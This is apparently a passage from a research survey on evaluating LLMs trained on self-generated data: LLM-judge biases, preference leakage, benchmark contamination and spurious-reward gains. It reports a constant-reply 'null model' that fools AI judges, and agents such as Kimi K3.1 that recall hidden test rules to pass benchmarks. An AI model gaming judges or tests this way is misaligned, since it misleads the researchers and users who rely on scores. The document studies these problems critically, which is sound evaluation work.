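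LIFT training did much less for instruction following in general. It added 40 points on LIFT's own benchmark but less than one point on AdvancedIF and on ComplexBench. The training reward and the benchmark use the same scoring function, including the same judge, so some of the 40 points may come from learning what Gemma accepts. Gemma's verdicts also matched those of human annotators only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1.)

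### Constraints that the model writes and judges

In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) used a model both to write constraints and to judge whether answers met them. They started with 5,120 instructions from existing sources. One copy of the model added constraints to these instructions and earned a higher reward when a second copy failed to meet more of them. The second copy then trained on the new instructions, with a reward equal to the share of constraints it met. Frozen versions of the second copy removed contradictory instructions and judged the answers.

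After three rounds of SEIF, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.9% to 78.6% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same model with programs as judges and raised its score from 74.7% to 89.1%, but they used IFEval's own constraint types. SEIF's reward also depends only on the constraints. Even so, the Qwen model's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, rose from 57.2 to 63.8, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stayed at about 47, so neither score fell as Tülu's did on AlpacaEval.

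### Benchmarks with an LLM judge

A judge can detect when an answer ignores the question, which is why Tülu's decline showed up on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval. Most research on self-generated data uses three judge-based benchmarks, normally with a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Grades each reply from 1 to 10 | Average of 160 grades |
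| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's | Average probability of preferring the model's answer |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares the answer with an early GPT-4's, in both orders | Win rate |

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand in eight categories, from role play to mathematics. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected Arena-Hard's prompts from 200,000 that real users had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on qualities such as specificity and required expertise, then sampled 500 from the topics that rated highly.

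A small amount of training can considerably raise the score a judge gives a model without adding much to the model's knowledge. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that such a dataset quickly teaches a style that GPT-4, the judge, rates highly. Users benefit from clear, complete answers, so the MT-Bench gain has value, but it doesn't show that the model knows more.

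### Length control

Judges tend to prefer long answers, which easily distorts scores. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied only the instruction about length they gave GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, starts from a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

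$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the reference model, $\Delta$ is the two answers' difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the effect of length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The length term is then set to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all prompts.

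Suppose $\theta = -0.2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the last term is zero. The raw probability of winning is $\sigma(-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or 60%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%, so the model wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is still an estimate from observed preferences, and it covers only length. Headings, lists and bold text can also sway a judge, so Li, Chiang and colleagues added these to the regression for Arena-Hard. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to give more detail had raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but after this change it lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8.

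### Agreement with human raters

The best argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 raters, most of them graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation, they called its judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

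Agreement was about 70% when the two models were similar in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. A model's versions before and after a round of training are usually similar, so the judge's individual verdicts are least dependable when comparing them. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't remove any consistent bias.

The high correlations with Chatbot Arena have a similar limit. They show that a benchmark can rank models ranging from weak open ones to the best commercial ones much as people would. A training method that makes answers more attractive to the judge than to people could still gain several points while the correlation stayed high.

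These results also come from strong judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that they don't establish that smaller models, which researchers can run on their own computers, judge as well. The weaker judges of 2023 were easy to mislead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in each answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Many self-training methods rely on small models to judge their own answers, and GPT-4's results are weak evidence of how well small models do this.

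### The constant-answer attack

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. When the reply was ordinary self-praise, GPT-4 gave it win rates below 1%. A reply designed to confuse the judge scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control (the best verified model at the time had 57.5%), 83.0 on Arena-Hard (best 82.6) and 9.55 on MT-Bench (best 8.96). Length control raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% because the reply was short.

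Zheng, Pang and colleagues called for protection against cheating, but researchers kept using the benchmarks. In 2025, Yin and colleagues reported results for SAO on all three, and Pyatkin and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0. The attack shows that a very high score doesn't always mean good answers, which matters most when a training method optimises against a judge for a long time. It doesn't cast doubt on scores from ordinary models, because anyone who reads the null model's output can see that it is worthless.

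### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They had too little data to say whether this was a real bias. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher and Claude models lower than people did.

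Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a less obvious version, in which the judge favours a different model that has learned from the judge's text. Their experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on each set of answers, which produced three students. They did this with Mistral-7B and again with Qwen-2.5-14B.
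3. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each judged every pair of students from the same base model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

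Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. Each student then wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other model. Its average win rate is 50%, and the score is 20% because its win rate with its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. If both students again averaged 50%, a score of 37% would mean that each won about 69% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher.

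These are the scores, in percent:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

All the high scores involve Gemini. The measure only detects disagreement between judges, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these two are impartial. If both overrated the same kind of answer, the score would still be close to zero.

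The students seem to pick up their teacher's style, and the judge then rewards it. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing, where more than one answer can be good.

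### When related models write the data and judge the result

Li, Sun and colleagues also varied the relationship between the model that wrote the training data and the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Writer of the training data | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| A close relative from the same series | 8.9 |
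| A more distant relative from the same family | 2.8 |

Keeping the judge out of the training process is therefore not enough to prevent leakage if a model trained on the judge's outputs generated the data. Mixing in other text reduces leakage only in proportion to the amount added, since leakage rose steadily with the share of data from the related model.

After such training, a judge's score can rise because the answers are better or because they are closer to that judge's preferences, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed. Self-rewarding methods train a model toward its own preferences, so if the same model or a related one then evaluates the result, the score partly measures how well the training instilled those preferences. An unrelated judge gives a fairer estimate, and SAO's length-controlled gain varied widely from judge to judge.

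The leakage score also depends on the training method. It was 23.6% after SFT on a teacher's answers but 5.2% after DPO on pairs of answers that the teacher had ranked. This suggests that a related model passes on much more of its style by writing answers than by choosing between them.

SEIF's model judged its own training answers, but a program scores the answers on IFEval, so a judge that shares the model's preferences can't explain the gain there.

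### Which remedies work

Some biases have simple remedies. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A researcher can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. For mathematics, the judge can first solve the problem itself and then use that solution as a reference when grading, which reduced the number of wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted from 14 out of 20 to 3.

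Combining judges from different companies reduces self-preference. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together matched human rankings slightly better than either did alone.

Preference leakage is harder to remove. Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs of answers, one of which came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers and 15.6 when the judge reasoned before deciding. Only a correction based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points.

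Researchers can also tune a judge for a particular benchmark. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against a model's training habits, such as writing code without comments or giving a deliberately wrong answer. It uses the best judge and prompt for each of eight instruction types, and the judge's agreement with human experts rose from 88% to 98%. This tuning required expert scores for a set of answers, and few papers on self-generated data collect such scores.

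## Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score is evidence of how well a model solves new problems only if the model has not trained on the test problems. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close equivalents in the training data. Web text often contains them by accident. Self-generated data can contain them too, because a model that has memorized a test can reproduce its questions in the training data it generates.

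### Grades of contamination

An exact copy repeats a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, where one problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. They found a function in Olmo 3's public training data that does the same job. It uses recursion where MBPP's solution uses a stack, so the two programs share almost no text. A training problem also counts as a semantic duplicate if it includes the test question as a special case.

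The loosest form of overlap with a test is training on look-alike tasks, which are new questions of the same type and format. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, count this as "benchmaxxing" when a developer does it to raise a score, and use "benchleaking" for training on the test examples themselves. Practice on look-alike tasks can teach a real skill, and no sharp line separates it from ordinary training. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) distinguishes training data with similar problems from training data that imitates a benchmark's typical line of reasoning.

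Exact copies of test questions in the training data can raise a model's score without teaching it anything else. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy changed little with ten copies or fewer but rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. Even the largest model, with 344 million parameters, couldn't solve competition problems without memorizing them, so contamination could help these models only through recall. Larger models may also learn something from test questions that helps with other questions.

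### How test questions get into self-generated data

When a developer asks a model to invent programming problems, it may reproduce one from a benchmark it was trained on. A search for matching text can catch the problem if the wording is unchanged, but will miss a reworded copy. Rewording is more likely if the developer uses a high sampling temperature or instructs the model to vary the problems.

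Duplicates can also arise without memorization. A five-line Python function can do only a limited number of useful things, so a model that writes 74,000 programming tasks, as in SelfCodeAlign, will probably reinvent some of MBPP's 500 test problems.

The selection step can then raise the share of memorized questions. Suppose 1% of the prompts a model writes are memorized test questions, and it answers 95% of those correctly but only 20% of the others. After a filter removes the wrong answers, memorized questions make up 4.6% of the training set. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in web text. The classifiers that developers use to select high-quality pages tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores, so filtering for quality may increase contamination.

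Few studies have measured contamination in synthetic data directly. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes an audit of web pages that language models had rewritten in formats such as tutorials. The audit flagged every document that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. In the worst case, it flagged 5,991 of 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. That is a small share, but most of the benchmarks covered so far have fewer than 5,991 questions. Some of the matches may be common phrases, and the audit could not detect reworded questions.

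*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) reports a smaller check, done by hand, that did look for rewording. Language models wrote new questions about passages from two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA. For DROP, 9 of 50 sampled questions paraphrased a question that people had written about the same passage, while for CondaQA none of 50 did. The models may have remembered the original questions, or people and models may tend to ask the same things about those passages. Either way, the overlap is the same problem for anyone who trains on such questions and then tests on DROP.

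### The continuation probe

Qin and colleagues tested whether four base models could recite benchmark questions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether these matched other questions in the test set.

Their matching rule was strict. The generated text had to contain the complete question, all its answer options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own program, and a different program that worked did not count. The table shows the share of each test set that the models reproduced, in percent:

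| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| MBPP | 9.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
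| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the questions in the same order as the test set. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". Chance can't plausibly explain matches like these. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that sees one of the pair can write the other without having seen it, which would explain why all four models have similar scores on this benchmark.

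The probe can also miss leaked questions. HumanEval+ has the same tasks as HumanEval, but ERNIE's rate on it is only 6.1%, probably because HumanEval+ has different reference programs, so the match fails. Likewise, the zeros for MATH-500 don't prove that the models never trained on it, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

### Giving leaked questions no credit

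To estimate how much of a score depends on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

Let $\ell$ be the share of questions that leaked, $a_L$ the model's accuracy on those questions and $a_U$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

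$$\text{reported score} = \ell a_L + (1-\ell)a_U, \qquad \text{no-credit score} = (1-\ell)a_U$$

The no-credit score is a lower bound on ability because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7% because only six of the 164 problems remain once the leaked ones are excluded. ERNIE solved all six, so 3.7% is the highest no-credit score it could get.

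The bound can be very low. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% because the lower score counts only correct answers to the fifth of the questions that it did not reproduce. ERNIE answered about 86% of those questions correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the questions it did not reproduce were new to the model and equally difficult, leakage would have added about five points to its score, far less than the 74-point drop.

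That condition may not hold, because the model may have trained on questions that the probe missed. The model still gets full credit for those questions, so even the no-credit score could be too high. The ranking is also hard to interpret, because if two models are equally able, the one that recites more questions gets the lower score.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026), tests whether a coding agent can handle a changed version of a familiar task. It modifies the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lower-case file names, and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, equivalent to about 12 tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, equivalent to about 14 tasks.

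DeepSWE was supposed to be hard to contaminate. According to Epoch AI, its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects, so the solutions shouldn't appear in those projects' public code. The models' lower scores on MaxxBench may mean that they had overfitted to DeepSWE or similar tasks, but MaxxBench's extra requirements may also make its tasks harder. Testing a model from before DeepSWE's release would help to separate these explanations, because it could not have overfitted to DeepSWE.

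There is more direct evidence that some agents have learned the contents of hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule.

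In Qin and colleagues' replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for K3. A language model identified these cases, so some may be mistakes. For example, one task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden tests check. Chorale ranges are fairly standard, so this example is weak evidence by itself, but the difference between the two models is stronger evidence.

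A model could learn these unstated requirements through reinforcement learning without reading the tests. If it practises on the benchmark's tasks, the reward shows which answers pass, and the model can work out the requirements by trial and error. Nobody has shown that this happened with Kimi K3.1. If it did, searching the training text for the tests would find nothing, because the model would have written all the answers itself. Methods that give the model its failed tests as feedback, such as SDPO, would reveal the requirements even more directly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a different kind of leak, in which GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from published release notes.

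### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They converted the training texts and test questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. For each test question, they took the 100 closest items from each of five training datasets. They used one language model to classify each item as a semantic duplicate or not, and a stronger one to check the positive results.

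Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and has since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the MBPP and CodeForces figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. Their manual check found that this judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate, but also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 500 candidates per question, even a 1% false acceptance rate would give nearly every question at least one false duplicate, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well the second check removed these errors. A figure much less sensitive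 to them is the 28% of CodeForces problems whose closest training item was a duplicate. The MBPP result is also more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

### Gains on unseen questions

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, using answers by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems based on stories, such as murder mysteries. Scores are in percent, and for MuSR and ZebraLogic the table shows the type of semantic duplicate that helped most on the seen half:

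| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the seen half, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. On MBPP, training on exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, while training on semantic duplicates helped with both halves. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

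A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on the other 125 questions than they did when trained without the duplicates. The gain was 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

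Duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the training set, which is probably not a natural rate for that benchmark. Olmo 3's data contained no MuSR duplicates, and MBPP's short, generic tasks probably have far more duplicates than most benchmarks do. For Olmo 3, the gap also grew partly because the clean run's accuracy fell by 6.4 points between the fifth and tenth passes.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the result as "shallow generalization", meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their control benchmarks provide little support for this. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the test may be too hard for the model to show a real improvement. For ZebraLogic they used science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the best matched,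 and the score on it rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates.

They also trained on texts with similar embeddings that were not duplicates, and found no such gains. But the closest texts to MuSR in Olmo 3's data were not very close and included no problems of that kind. So the control shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but not whether practice on new problems of the same type would have worked as well as practice on duplicates.

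Training on test sets can also raise scores on other benchmarks. Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training their French-English models on mixes that contained test sets, and the models' scores became competitive with similar models, even on benchmarks left out of the mix. But even when test sets made up 75% of the mix, the models were only modestly ahead of other open models, and the quality of their ordinary writing declined somewhat.

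### What each detection method misses

| Method | Sign of contamination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | A training text shares a run of words with a test question | Misses reworded questions |
| Embeddings and a judge | A training text has the same content as a test question | Requires access to the training data |
| Completion probes | The model can recite test questions | Misses questions it learned from but can't recite |
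| Probability tests | The model finds test text unusually predictable | Weakens after reinforcement learning |
| Fresh replicas | The score drops on newly written questions | Misses gains that extend to the whole question type |
| Dated problems | The score drops on problems newer than the training data | Misses new problems that repeat old ideas |

Developers mostly look for test questions in training data by checking for overlapping n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words or tokens. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and removes any training example that contains at least half of them. It applies the same rule to its reinforcement learning prompts. A paraphrase that changes every eighth word leaves none of these phrases intact, so it passes the filter.

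Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best was a search for matching 50-character strings, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered this data, so many of the easily detected duplicates were probably gone, and the filters would remove a larger share from raw text. But the duplicates left after filtering are the ones that can affect a finished model.

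Embeddings can find reworded questions, but problems with similar content aren't always equivalent. In Olmo 3's data, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and the share fell steeply at lower similarities, so a judge has to check the candidates. The search also requires access to the training data. Developers can search the data they generate, but usually not the data used to train the starting model.

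Completion probes require access only to the model. Researchers can let it continue past its answer, or show it the first part of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest. The next section describes an audit of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 that raises the problem of test questions in the training data.

A fresh replica is a set of new questions written to match an existing benchmark. A model that has memorized the benchmark's answers will score lower on the replica. But MuSR accuracy rose equally on both halves, so comparing them would have shown no sign of contamination. A replica can also be harder or easier than the original by accident.

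A model can't have memorized problems that are newer than its training data, so it can't recite them when it generates new training data. Developers still have to check the dates of the post-training data, which is often newer than the pretraining data. New contest problems can also reuse old algorithms, so a model may already have practised a semantic duplicate.

### Why detection weakens after reasoning training

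Probability tests rely on models usually giving higher probability to text they have trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors, most of which use probabilities in some form. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on ordinary problems and half the questions from six benchmarks, then with GRPO on clean problems.

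A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen question from the training half a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. A detector based on the model's average loss scored 75.5% after SFT and 61.3% after GRPO. With more GRPO, its AUROC fell to near 50%. The model still benefited from the test questions it had trained on. Its average benchmark score was 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had received the same training without any test questions.

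GRPO made the model more confident in general, so the probabilities for seen and unseen questions became more alike. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much GRPO gains from changing a token's probability in one update. Without clipping, the detector's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Ordinary rejection sampling, which has no clipping, didn't hide the contamination either. Whether a detector works may therefore depend on the kind of self-training used.

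Detection was harder still for models that already reasoned at length. When Wang and colleagues trained such models on test questions with written-out reasoning, scores rose but most detectors did little better than guessing. The models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. Outsiders usually don't have the reasoning text used in training, so they can't check whether the model assigns that text an unusually high probability.

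### Contamination in before-and-after comparisons

Any contamination in the base model affects its scores both before and after further training. The effect cancels out when the two scores are compared only if the training doesn't change how easily the model retrieves memorized answers.

Suppose a model has memorized a 200-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.99. It will reproduce the whole solution in 13% of attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.999 per token, it will do so in 82% of attempts, although it has learned nothing new. Many self-training methods make likely answers more likely in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues found the reverse effect when they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1. The accuracy of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

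In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested the effect of leaked test questions on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining two copies of each model on 25 billion tokens, one with clean data and the other with data that included the GSM8K and MBPP test questions five times near the start. The contaminated models scored higher at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of this training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that leaked answers have a larger effect when they are repeated more often, and that the effect can fade during later training.

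Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on clean data, with either SFT or GRPO, and the contaminated version moved ahead again. Its lead was more than 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. If the clean version improved from 50% to 56% and the contaminated version from 50% to 59%, a third of the contaminated version's gain would come from the leaked questions, and inspecting its new training data would not reveal this.

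The individual differences are uncertain because, for scores near 50%, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points on GSM8K and 6.2 on MBPP. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the similar pattern across models. After SFT, the contaminated models led only on the contaminated benchmarks, but after GRPO they also led, by less, on HumanEval and on GSM-Plus, a modified version of GSM8K. Some of what GRPO recovered may therefore have been useful skill.

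Contamination can also hide an improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on MATH's separate training problems. Afterward, the models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set predicted its solutions less well, because they lost some of what they had memorized. But on altered problems, most of the models' predictions improved.

Comparing two training methods on the same base model doesn't fully correct for test questions in the training data, because one method may bring back more memorized material than the other. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, SFT increased the contaminated model's lead more than GRPO did for every model except the smallest. If the problems used to test a model before and after training are newer than all the training data, the model can't recall exact copies of them, although semantic duplicates can still affect the result.

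## New ability or easier use of existing ability

Training can raise a score without teaching a model anything new, if it makes the model use a skill or a memorized answer that it already had. An extreme case comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and rewarded each answer by the equivalent of a coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. Other rewards gave these gains:

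| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | It matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, the random and incorrect rewards left scores roughly flat or lowered them.

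This is a problem for any method that reports gains without outside supervision. Rewards based on majority votes gained only 5.7 points more than rewards assigned by coin toss. A large gain on this model and benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes, and the same applies to rewards based on a model's confidence or its own judgement. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods on ten models, one that used votes on the test questions as the reward and one that used a single labelled problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

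### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse with the official chat template, which it had not seen in pretraining, than with the question alone. Training with almost any reward can teach the model to handle the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the two disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. From the higher score, random rewards gained 6.5 points and correct rewards gained 14.2. The lower starting score could account for most of the random-reward gain, though probably not all of it.

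### Memorized answers

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had seen the benchmark before. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often it did, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
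| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. When questions were truncated, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of those from MATH-500 and 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model.

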